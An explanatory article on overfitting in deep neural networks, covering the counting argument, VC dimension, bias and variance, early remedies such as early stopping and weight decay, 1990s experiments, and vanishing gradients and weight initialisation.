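# Overfitting in deep networks: how real the risk is, and what the history of training failures shows

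## What overfitting is and why it was expected

A model overfits when it matches its training data in a way that makes its predictions on new data from the same source worse than they could be. Statisticians knew the problem from curve fitting long before neural networks became useful, and they usually advised keeping the number of adjustable numbers in a model small relative to the amount of data. Deep neural networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, yet they usually predict well. Larger networks even tend to predict better than smaller ones, according to the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021).

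### Networks, loss and held-out data

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Numbers describing the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, enter the first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed rule such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". A "deep" network has many layers. Changing the weights can change the function the network computes, although many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the relation between weights and functions the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

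Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, called labels. A loss function measures the network's error on those examples as a single number, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that number. People usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction of each adjustment from a small random batch of examples.

Two averages matter here. The training error of a function $f$ is its average loss over the $n$ training examples, and its generalisation error is its expected loss over the whole source $P$ from which the examples came:

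$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute the generalisation error, because nobody has all of $P$. People estimate it by keeping some examples out of training and measuring the error on them. Careful practitioners split these held-out data into a validation set for choosing among models and a test set for one final measurement, the test error. If someone tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the lowest test error, they have used the test set for validation, and that error will be too low an estimate of the generalisation error. People often blur this distinction. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states that the accuracies reported in the book are really validation accuracies.

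The estimate also depends on the assumption that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. If the source changes, a low test error does not guarantee a low error on examples from the new source unless we also assume something about how the two sources are related.

### Interpolation, overfitting and misgeneralisation

People use "overfitting" loosely for three different things, and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

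Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. A model is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable weights to do this in many different ways. Interpolation does not always make predictions worse. The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example, so its training error is always zero. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a later chapter of the same textbook, points out that under mild conditions the rule's predictions still approach the best possible as examples accumulate. Clean labels are one of those conditions. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training data and the new data. The best possible predictor then disagrees with 10 per cent of new labels. The nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with $2\times0.1\times0.9=18$ per cent,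 even with unlimited examples, because it errs whenever exactly one of the copied label and the new label is wrong.

Those eight extra points are overfitting, which means predicting worse on new data from the same source than the training data allowed. A gap between training error and held-out error does no harm by itself, though some writers call the gap overfitting. A network with no training errors and 5 per cent held-out errors has a gap, but it predicts new data better than a network with 8 per cent of each. Evidence of overfitting has to come from a comparison, for instance one showing that the same network predicted held-out data better earlier in training, or that a smaller network predicts it better now. A model can overfit without fitting its training data perfectly.

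Misgeneralisation is learning a rule that fits the training data and passes held-out tests from the same source, but differs from the intended rule when conditions change. By the ordinary measure, a system that does this has not overfitted. A reader comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) gives an example from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. More test levels of the same kind could not have revealed the difference, because going right also reached the coin in all of them. Moving the coin reveals it, and randomising the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes the general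 point that a model can succeed on held-out data by using a shortcut that fails on somewhat different data.

### The counting argument

The belief that too many parameters lead to overfitting was widely held. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) quotes, as an expression of this belief, a joke Enrico Fermi credited to John von Neumann, that four parameters were enough to fit an elephant and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard statistics textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

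Much of the belief's intuitive appeal comes from a counting argument, which infers that an outcome will probably have a property because more of the possible outcomes have it than lack it. Belrose and Pope wrote a version of this argument as a parody, in a dispute over whether AI systems might come to deceive their trainers. Their version, with its hidden step made explicit, is as follows:

1. Many different functions fit the training data exactly, because the data fix the outputs only for the training inputs.
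2. A large enough network can represent all or nearly all of these functions.
3. The overwhelming majority of them predict badly on inputs outside the training set.
4. Training picks among the fitting functions as if at random.
5. So the trained network will almost certainly predict badly on new inputs.

Mingard and colleagues study a case small enough that every possible function can be counted. A Boolean function of 7 inputs takes seven yes-or-no answers and returns a single yes or no. One example is the function that returns yes if at least four of the seven answers are yes. There are $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 labels, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3\times10^{38}$. Suppose the labels of 64 inputs are fixed as training data and the other 64 inputs are held out. Each held-out input can still take either label, so $2^{64}$ functions, about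 18 billion billion, fit the training data perfectly. The network in this experiment, with ten layers and 40 units in each hidden layer, can provably express all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier studied the 7-input case with only two hidden layers, and checked that their network could express almost all of the functions.

Step 3 is a matter of binomial coefficients. The number of fitting functions that get exactly $k$ of the 64 held-out labels right is $\binom{64}{k}$. The typical function gets 32 right, which is what a coin would get, and more than 95 per cent of the functions get between 24 and 40. About one in 26,000 gets at least 48. For at least 58 right, roughly 91 per cent accuracy, the share is

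$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=58}^{64}\binom{64}{k}=\frac{83{,}278{,}001}{2^{64}}\approx 4.5\times10^{-12},$$

or about 4.5 in a trillion. Exactly one function gets all 64. Mingard and colleagues included as a baseline an "unbiased learner", which chooses uniformly among the functions that fit, and it did no better than chance on the held-out inputs, as it had to.

On realistic tasks the numbers become too extreme to mean much. Belrose and Pope do the same count for a network that other researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those 992 sums, and the share of those functions that get even half of the other sums right was too small for their software to compute. Yet the trained network did generalise to sums outside its training set, so something in the argument is wrong, at least for that network.

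### Curves through the same points

The older illustration of the same idea uses polynomials. Belrose and Pope trace it to the 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, where the data are ten noisy points around a sine curve. An order-3 polynomial follows the curve well. An order-9 polynomial has ten coefficients, just enough to pass through all ten points, but it swings wildly between them, with coefficients as large as a million. At order 10 and above, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points.

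A smaller case shows why. Take three points on a straight line, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The line $y=x$ passes through them, and so does

$$y = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

for every value of $c$, since the added term is zero at each of the three points. At $x=3$ the prediction is $3+6c$. With $c=10$ that is 63, and with $c=-10$ it is $-57$. The data leave $c$ entirely open, and anyone who picked it at random from a wide range would almost always predict something absurd.

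But people who fit curves can use a penalty to choose $c$ instead of picking it at random. Wilson adds $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ to the loss, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so a coefficient of the same size is penalized more on a higher power. For the three points above, with $\gamma=10$, the curve with the smallest penalty has $c\approx-0.01$ and predicts 2.94 at $x=3$, very near the straight line. The procedure would still choose a wild curve if fitting the data required one.

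Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with plain polynomials of orders 15 and 2, on three problems and with varying amounts of data, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others throughout. It can represent exactly the same curves as the plain polynomial of order 15, so steps 1 to 3 of the counting argument apply equally to both, but the penalty changes step 4.

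### The step that carries the weight

Belrose and Pope reject this step, which they identify as an application of the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour some. Coins and dice obey the rule because people made them to, but nobody designed gradient descent to choose every function with equal probability. The result also depends on what one counts. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so counting settings can give a quite different result from counting functions.

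In the 7-input case, a learner that picks at random among the fitting functions doesn't get better at predicting unseen labels with more data. Even with 127 of the 128 labels, two functions still fit, one for each possible label of the last combination of inputs, so it has only a 50% chance of guessing that label correctly. If step 4 were right, no system flexible enough to represent every function could learn, however much data it had. A learner that generalises must favour some fitting functions over others before it sees the data, and whatever makes it do so is called its inductive bias.

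Such a bias helps only if it suits the task. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs, and Mingard and colleagues found that their trained networks did poorly when the target was very complex. A network can therefore overfit even when the random-pick step is false, if its bias favors the wrong functions.

Not everyone who expected overfitting relied on the random-pick step. A more cautious version of the argument is that a very flexible model's perfect fit to its training data is not evidence that it will predict well. *Generalization* adds the necessary qualification that such a fit is not evidence of bad prediction either. The counterexamples don't contradict this version, which implies only that prediction has to be checked on held-out data.

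### Explicit regularisation and implicit bias

A preference among the functions that fit the training data can come from explicit regularisation, which is any technique used deliberately to guard against overfitting. Wilson's penalty is an example. Weight decay, the most common form in networks, adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to the loss. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Early stopping halts training when the error on validation data stops falling. (*Generalization Error in Deep Learning (2018)* classes early stopping as implicit, but it fits the definition here because people use it deliberately to guard against overfitting.) These techniques need not stop a network from being able to learn functions that generalise badly. Weight decay at its usual strengths still lets a network interpolate, so *Generalization in Deep Learning* suggests that it may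 work by making the inductive bias fit the data better.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others, even when they all have the same loss. For example, if a model has two weights and fits its one training example whenever $w_1+w_2=2$, then the pairs $(2,0)$, $(5,-3)$ and $(1,1)$ all have zero loss. Gradient descent on $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, starting from $(0,0)$, changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so if it converges, it arrives at $(1,1)$. This preference for small, equal weights comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from the loss.

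Implicit regularization still depends on human choices. The architecture, the scale of the starting weights and the step size that people choose are as much a part of the inductive bias as weight decay is.

As early as 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman was asking why heavily overparameterised networks do not overfit. If networks now generalise, the expectation of overfitting may have been wrong from the beginning, because networks and gradient descent always favoured good solutions. Or it may have been sound until people found remedies for the failures that occurred, and networks generalise today because of those remedies.

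## 1971–2000: capacity theory and early remedies

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to measure how flexible a class of functions is, and used it to state a condition under which a good fit to the training data guarantees good predictions. This theory came before researchers had much experience of overfitting in networks. Networks with hidden layers became practical to train only in the mid-1980s, when researchers took up backpropagation, an efficient way to compute how the loss changes with each weight.

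### VC dimension

The VC dimension measures the capacity of a class of functions by the labellings it can produce, not by its number of weights. There are $2^m$ ways to label $m$ inputs yes or no. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every one of those labellings, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. A straight line in a plane can label the points on one side yes and those on the other no. Lines can produce all eight labellings of the three corners of a triangle, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

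A class with VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ labellings of $m$ points when $m$ is larger than $d$. For lines and 300 points, that is about 20 million of the roughly $2\times10^{90}$ possible labellings. If a particular line is wrong on more than 10 per cent of the source, the chance that it labels 300 random examples without a mistake is below $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Multiplying that by 20 million gives a chance of less than one in a million that any such line fits all 300 examples. This is only the idea of the proof. The full proof needs an extra step and more examples because the labellings being counted depend on the sample. With enough data, then, anyone who finds a line that fits all of it can be almost certain that the line predicts well, no matter how they found it.

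The argument fails if the class can produce every labelling, because the number of labellings then grows faster than the chance of a lucky fit shrinks. The 7-input Boolean network from the previous section can express every function of its 128 possible inputs, so it shatters all 128, and VC theory gives no guarantee about what it learns from 64 of them.

### How many examples a network was thought to need

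Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to networks of threshold units, which output either $+1$ or $-1$. For a network with $W$ weights and $N$ units they proved that the VC dimension is below $2W\log_2(eN)$. They then showed that

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{32W}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{32N}{\epsilon}$$

random examples are enough for the following guarantee: if the network gets at least a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of them right, it will almost certainly get at least $1-\epsilon$ of new examples right.

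A network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 2,020 connections and 21 thresholds, so $W=2{,}041$ and $N=21$. For 90 per cent accuracy ($\epsilon=0.1$), the formula requires about 5.8 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought their constants were far too large, and suggested that $W/\epsilon$, without the constant and the logarithm, was a better guess. This gives about 20,000 examples, or ten for each weight. Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of adaptive circuits, had already recommended the same ratio, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice.

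They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed, which is about 625 for this network. With fewer, any learning algorithm has, on some possible source of data, at least a 1 per cent chance of choosing weights that miss the accuracy target even though better weights exist.

Neither result shows that a network trained on too few photographs or recordings will overfit. The upper bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient, but fewer may also be enough, and the lower bound applies to the worst possible source. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, called VC bounds probably too conservative because they have to hold for every source and every training algorithm. But many people took the lack of a guarantee as a rule against training with fewer examples. Lawrence and colleagues report often seeing advice in the literature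 never to use more parameters than data points.

### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat brought a different account over from statistics in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Imagine training the same kind of network on many different samples $D$ from one source. Write $f_D(x)$ for the prediction at input $x$ after training on $D$, and $g(x)$ for the best possible prediction there. The average squared error splits into two parts:

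$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D f_D(x)-g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D(x)-\mathbb{E}_D f_D(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and each model is trained three times, on a different sample each time. A rigid model predicts 7 every time, so it has no variance and a squared bias of 9. A very flexible model predicts 6, 10 and 14. Its average is correct, but its variance of 10.7 is larger than the rigid model's total error of 9. A model of intermediate flexibility predicts 8, 9 and 10. Its squared bias of 1 and variance of 0.7 give a total error of 1.7, the lowest of the three.

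People usually illustrated this with a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data falls as a model grows, because its bias shrinks, and then rises once the increase in variance outweighs this. The formula doesn't imply such a curve, because it holds for every learner and doesn't determine whether a network's variance keeps growing as weights are added. That has to be measured, and it may also depend on how long the network is trained.

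### What people saw when they trained networks

Morgan and Bourlard measured both effects, as they reported in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1990). They assigned 64 random points, each described by four numbers, to 16 classes, and added random noise twice, once to make the training set and once to make the test set. They then trained networks with 4 to 128 hidden units for 10,000 passes through the data, testing every 100 passes. Guessing would score about 6 per cent. These are their results when the range of the noise was half that of the original points:

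| Hidden units | Weights per training number | Test score, 5,000 passes | Test score, 10,000 passes | Training score, 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 32.2% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 33.6% | 29.4% | 78.3% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 39.4% | 34.2% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 5 | 40.8% | 33.6% | 86.9% |
| 128 | 10 | 40.5% | 28.1% | 91.1% |

The largest network's test score fell twelve percentage points between 5,000 and 10,000 passes, while its training score rose from 47 to 91 per cent. This is overfitting by the strict definition, since the same network had predicted better earlier. But at 5,000 passes the three largest networks were also the three best, so here size hurt only when combined with long training. Size hurt more when the data were noisier. When the noise had the same range as the data points, a network with 8 hidden units scored 24.7 per cent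 after 2,000 passes, and one with 128 units scored 17.7 per cent.

Morgan and Bourlard also trained networks to recognise 50 German speech sounds, using about 26,700 training examples from one speaker. A network with 20 hidden units got 62.7 per cent of the test examples right. One with 200 hidden units, and ten times the weights, did much better on the training data but slightly worse on the test, at 59.6 per cent. The larger network's test score is flattering, however, because Morgan and Bourlard stopped training when the test score no longer improved.

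A worse failure occurred in a network with fewer weights than training examples. In *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman tried to predict Tuesday's change in the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar from data up to Monday. Their network had 61 inputs, 5 hidden units and 2 outputs, with 315 connections in total, and they trained it on 501 examples. Without precautions, its predictions on other periods were "hopeless" almost from the start of training. Exchange rates are nearly all noise to such a forecaster, and even the successful version of the network explained only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the variance. Having fewer weights than examples evidently did not prevent overfitting, though Widrow's rule would have required some 3,000 examples.

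### How the remedies work

**Early stopping.** *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* gives the usual rule of stopping where the validation error is lowest. To see why this can help, suppose the loss is quadratic near its minimum, with curvature $\kappa$ along some direction in weight space. Starting from zero with step size $\eta$, gradient descent covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta\kappa)^t$ of the distance to the minimum along that direction in $t$ steps. After 50 steps, that is 99.5 per cent if $\eta\kappa=0.1$ and 5 per cent if $\eta\kappa=0.001$. If the real pattern lies along directions of high curvature, where a small change in the weights alters the fit a great deal, and the noise lies mostly along directions of low curvature, stopping at step 50 keeps nearly all of the pattern and leaves out most of the noise. Weigend (1993), in *On Overfitting and the Effective Number of Hidden Units*,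 found a similar order of learning in an actual network, which learned the main components of its problem one after another.

**Weight decay.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun each proposed this in 1987, according to Weigend and colleagues, who note that statisticians knew it as ridge regression. With the penalty added to the training loss $E$, the quantity to minimise and the gradient step become

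$$E(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2,\qquad w_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}.$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step unless fitting the data offsets the shrinkage. In the quadratic example, training ends at a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ of the way to the old minimum, so weight decay, like early stopping, mainly suppresses directions that the data hardly determine. Anders Krogh and John Hertz showed in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that the penalty removes weight components irrelevant to the fit and, at the right strength, also suppresses some of the noise in the targets.

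The same fractions give a better measure of size than the number of weights. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, derived the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]\approx\mathbb{E}[\text{training error}]+2\sigma^2\,\frac{p_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ the number of examples. For a linear model $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the sum of $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$ over all directions. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and $\lambda=1$, with $\kappa=10$ in 20 directions and $\kappa=0.01$ in the other 980. The effective number of parameters is then about 28.

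Weigend and colleagues used a variant, weight-elimination, with the penalty $\lambda\sum_i \frac{w_i^2/w_0^2}{1+w_i^2/w_0^2}$. A weight much larger than the chosen scale $w_0$ adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty regardless of its size, and a weight much smaller than $w_0$ adds almost nothing. Training therefore tends to keep a few useful weights and push the others to zero. In the exchange-rate network, only one or two of the five hidden units remained. Adding new random noise to the inputs each time an example was presented also prevented overfitting in that network.

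In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla pruned trained networks by removing weights. The size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance, so they estimated how much the training loss would rise if they set weight $w_i$ to zero. Near a minimum this is roughly $\tfrac12 h_{ii}w_i^2$, where $h_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. A weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 scores 0.02 and a weight of 0.2 with curvature 4 scores 0.08, so they would remove the larger weight first. They deleted the lowest-scoring weights, retrained, and repeated. Baum and Haussler had given a theoretical reason to expect pruning to help by proving that a network reduced during training needs hardly more examples than if its smaller design had been known from the start.

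**Bayesian methods.** A penalty on the weights can also be read as a prior, meaning a belief about the weights before seeing any data. If the prior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the weights that minimise the loss plus weight decay are the most probable ones given the data. David MacKay used this reading to choose $\lambda$ without a validation set. He compared values of $\lambda$ by the probability each assigns to the training data, averaged over all the weights it allows. A very small $\lambda$ allows a wide range of weights, so it spreads its probability over many possible data sets and gives little to the one that occurred. Radford Neal averaged the predictions of many sampled weight settings instead of relying on one. He argued that with a suitable prior there was no statistical reason to limit a network's size to suit the amount of data.

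### Evidence that large networks were safe

Others had reached a similar view by experiment. Gale Martin and James Pittman trained networks on hand-printed letters and digits, and reported in 1991 "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting capacity improved generalisation. Breiman's question about overparameterised networks comes from *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995). He listed it among several questions that seemed to have conflicting answers, including what the effective number of parameters in a network might be.

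Lawrence and colleagues deliberately used no remedy for overfitting except a fixed limit on training time. They generated data from a random network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to imitate it. With 2,000 examples, average test error was lowest at 40 hidden units. With 200 examples, all these networks had more weights than examples, and the one with 30 hidden units did best, though all predicted rather poorly. Networks smaller than the original did even worse. In a face-recognition task, a network with 364 times more parameters than training points beat smaller ones.

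Lawrence and colleagues attributed part of this to gradient descent, which never found the best weights for the small networks. They expected the advantage of size to disappear if it did. The experiment refutes the simple rule against having more weights than examples, but its artificial data contained little or no noise, so it provides little evidence about a case like exchange rates.

The broadest test came from Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000). They trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, steering a car from camera images and predicting a robot's sonar readings. They limited the training sets to between 100 and 1,000 examples so that overfitting could occur. The oversized networks generalised worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the loss was so small that it took many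 repeated runs to confirm. Choosing a network slightly too small was usually worse than choosing one far too large. Small networks could also overfit badly if trained too long, as happened on the pronunciation task.

They then compared the 800-unit network's predictions throughout its training on pronunciation with those of the best network of each smaller size. Its predictions were closest at first to those of the best 10-unit network, then the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. So a large network stopped at the right moment has learned roughly what a network of the ideal size would have learned. They proposed that this happens because the weights start small and need many updates to become large, and a network with small weights can compute only fairly smooth functions.

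Early stopping was only part of the explanation. A network with 151 weights, trained to completion on 21 noisy points from a sine curve, still gave a smooth fit, while a polynomial of order 20 oscillated between the points. Caruana and colleagues also replaced backpropagation's plain gradient steps with conjugate gradient, a faster optimiser that uses information about curvature, and kept the networks and data the same. The networks reached a lower training error but overfitted significantly. The large networks' resistance to overfitting therefore depended on how they were trained, and changing the optimiser alone could remove it.

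In 1997 Peter Bartlett proved a theorem from which he concluded that good generalisation depends more on the size of a network's weights than on their number. As Caruana and colleagues summarise it, the number of examples needed for classification grows as $A^{2l}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $A$ bounds the total magnitude of the weights and $l$ is the number of layers. Doubling $A$ in a two-layer network therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 16. Adding units does not increase it if $A$ stays the same. The theorem gave weight decay and early stopping a theoretical justification that counting weights could not, because both methods keep weights small without removing any. It also agreed with Caruana and colleagues' finding that backpropagation typically left smaller weights in their networks than conjugate gradient did.

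Some early results even suggested that test error might fall again after rising along the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the observation to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data, choosing the solution with the smallest weights whenever several fit the data exactly. Test error peaked where the number of examples equalled the number of features and fell on either side. Manfred Opper and colleagues proved a version of this in 1990, and Robert Duin found such curves on real data in 2000.

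Extra features can help, as a small example shows. Suppose the only training example has one feature, with value 0.1, and a target of 1. The only exact fit has a weight of 10, so the model predicts 10 for a new input whose feature is 1. Now give the training example a second feature, with value 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and the smallest is about $(0.1, 0.99)$, which makes predictions much less sensitive to the first feature. The models that showed this pattern were all linear, and some other linear classifiers showed no peak in test error. Researchers established the pattern in neural networks only much later, under the name "double descent".

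### How common it was, and which came first

Overfitting was common enough that *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* called the received wisdom about it folklore. Warren Sarle, in the FAQ for the newsgroup comp.ai.neural-nets, cited the many posts "pleading for help" as proof that networks do not generalise automatically. This evidence does not show how often networks overfit, because people who post to a newsgroup usually already have a problem, and researchers who present a remedy have a reason to pick a problem that needs one. The training sets were also tiny by later standards: 64 points for Morgan and Bourlard, 501 trading days for Weigend and colleagues, and 63 spectrograms for a speech task in Chauvin's *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks* (1989). The controlled comparisons suggest that training too long on few or noisy examples was a frequent cause of overfitting,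 and that excess network size alone was a weaker and less consistent cause.

Overfitting was easy to notice. Anyone who held out some examples could see the error on them rise while the training error fell, often within a single run, and could test a remedy the same day.

Some remedies for overfitting were available before neural networks ran into trouble, but researchers also adopted remedies after seeing failures. Ridge regression and testing on held-out data were established statistical methods, and Hinton and LeCun proposed weight decay within about a year of backpropagation's becoming popular. But Morgan and Bourlard say they began stopping training early because their speech research had shown them the need, before they ran the simulations that explained it. Weigend and colleagues also had a failure to learn from, since they could compare their successful network with an unprotected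 one that failed.

Teaching about network size changed accordingly. In her university lecture notes on neural networks, Patricia Riddle sets no limit on the number of hidden units. She writes that extra units beyond a certain minimum make little difference to accuracy if cross-validation is used to decide when to stop training, but often make overfitting worse if it isn't.

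## 1991–2015: why deep networks failed to train

Most of the networks in those early experiments had a single hidden layer. Researchers expected deeper networks to learn more complicated functions, but extra layers usually made the results worse. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) states that before 2006 nobody appears to have trained deep multi-layer networks successfully. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image, were a partial exception. In the best-documented cases, the deep networks did badly even on their own training data, which overfitting cannot explain. Overfitting was still a reasonable thing to suspect, because more layers usually mean more weights.

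### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a network with two hidden layers gets 10 per cent of its training examples and 15 per cent of the held-out ones wrong, while a network with five hidden layers gets 30 and 32 per cent wrong. If the deeper network could represent everything the shallower one does, better weights exist and the optimiser failed to find them. If the deeper network had instead got no training examples wrong but 20 per cent of the held-out ones, it would have overfitted. Someone who mistakes an optimisation failure for overfitting may remove units or add weight decay, making the training data even harder to fit.

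Low training error doesn't always mean that optimisation succeeded. *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) points out that the top two layers of a large network can easily fit a training set, so training error can be low even when the layers below have learned little of use. The result looks like overfitting, although the problem began with optimisation. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by generating new examples without limit. The network never sees the same example twice, so its error on each new batch measures both how well it is learning and how well it generalises.

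### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In his 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter explained why gradient descent has trouble learning connections between distant events, as did Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi in a 1994 paper. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and combine each item $x_t$ with a summary $h_{t-1}$ of everything before it, so that $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$. A recurrent network that reads 100 words behaves like a 100-layer network whose layers all share the same weights.

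Backpropagation calculates how an early summary affects a later one by multiplying the effects of all the steps between them:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_0}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, a common choice at the time, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its slope is never more than $\tfrac14$. If each layer is a single sigmoid unit and the weights between the units are all 1, ten layers multiply the derivative by at most $0.25^{10}$, or about one millionth, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights at the start of the chain. Weights of 4 would cancel the factor of a quarter, but only while each unit's total input stays near zero, because the slope drops below 0.02 at a total input of 4.

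Multiplying many numbers slightly above 1 makes the derivatives explode instead. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step gives 0.000027, and a factor of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) explains the harm in each case. When the derivatives vanish, the effects of recent inputs swamp those of distant ones. When they explode, the gradient is still correct for an infinitely small step, but gradient descent takes finite steps, and a very large one can move the weights to much worse values. Vanishing is more common than exploding in recurrent networks, according to *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023).

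Vanishing and exploding gradients differ from overfitting because the network misses a connection that is present in its training data, so the training loss stays high or suddenly jumps. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy for vanishing gradients, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM adds to the old contents of its memory cells instead of passing them through a sigmoid at every step, so the derivative from one step to the next can stay close to 1. For exploding gradients, *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) describes a simple remedy that Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio suggested in 2013, which is to shrink any gradient longer than a chosen threshold while keeping its direction. With a threshold of 5, this means dividing a gradient of length 500 by 100.

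### Badly chosen starting weights

In an ordinary deep network, the size of the starting weights helps determine whether gradients shrink. Glorot and Bengio showed that if every layer has $n$ units that respond almost linearly at first, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient passing back through it by $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(W)$ is the variance of the starting weights. People commonly drew those weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, which gives them a variance of $1/(3n)$. Each layer therefore cuts the gradient's variance to a third. Five layers cut it by a factor of 243, and twenty by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

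Glorot and Bengio instead drew the weights between $\pm\sqrt{6/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the sizes of the layers on either side. This makes the factor exactly 1 when the layers are equally wide. For layers of 1,000 units, the range grows from about $\pm0.032$ to $\pm0.055$, so the fix was only to make the starting weights about 1.7 times larger.

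They tested it on an unlimited supply of computer-generated images, each containing one or two shapes. The network had to choose among nine possible combinations of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, so random guessing would be wrong 89 per cent of the time. They also used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Here are the test errors for networks with five hidden layers. The tanh function resembles the sigmoid but ranges from $-1$ to 1.

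| Units | Starting weights | Unlimited shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Old | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh | Old | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh | New | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

A shortage of data cannot explain the 82.61 per cent error, because the supply of images was unlimited. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers at first send up signals that have little to do with the right answer, so gradient descent pushes the outputs of the top hidden layer towards zero. For a tanh unit, zero is the middle of the range, where the slope is greatest, but for a sigmoid unit it is the flat end, so almost no gradient gets back to the lower layers. Sigmoid networks with four hidden layers eventually escaped from this state, but those with five never did.

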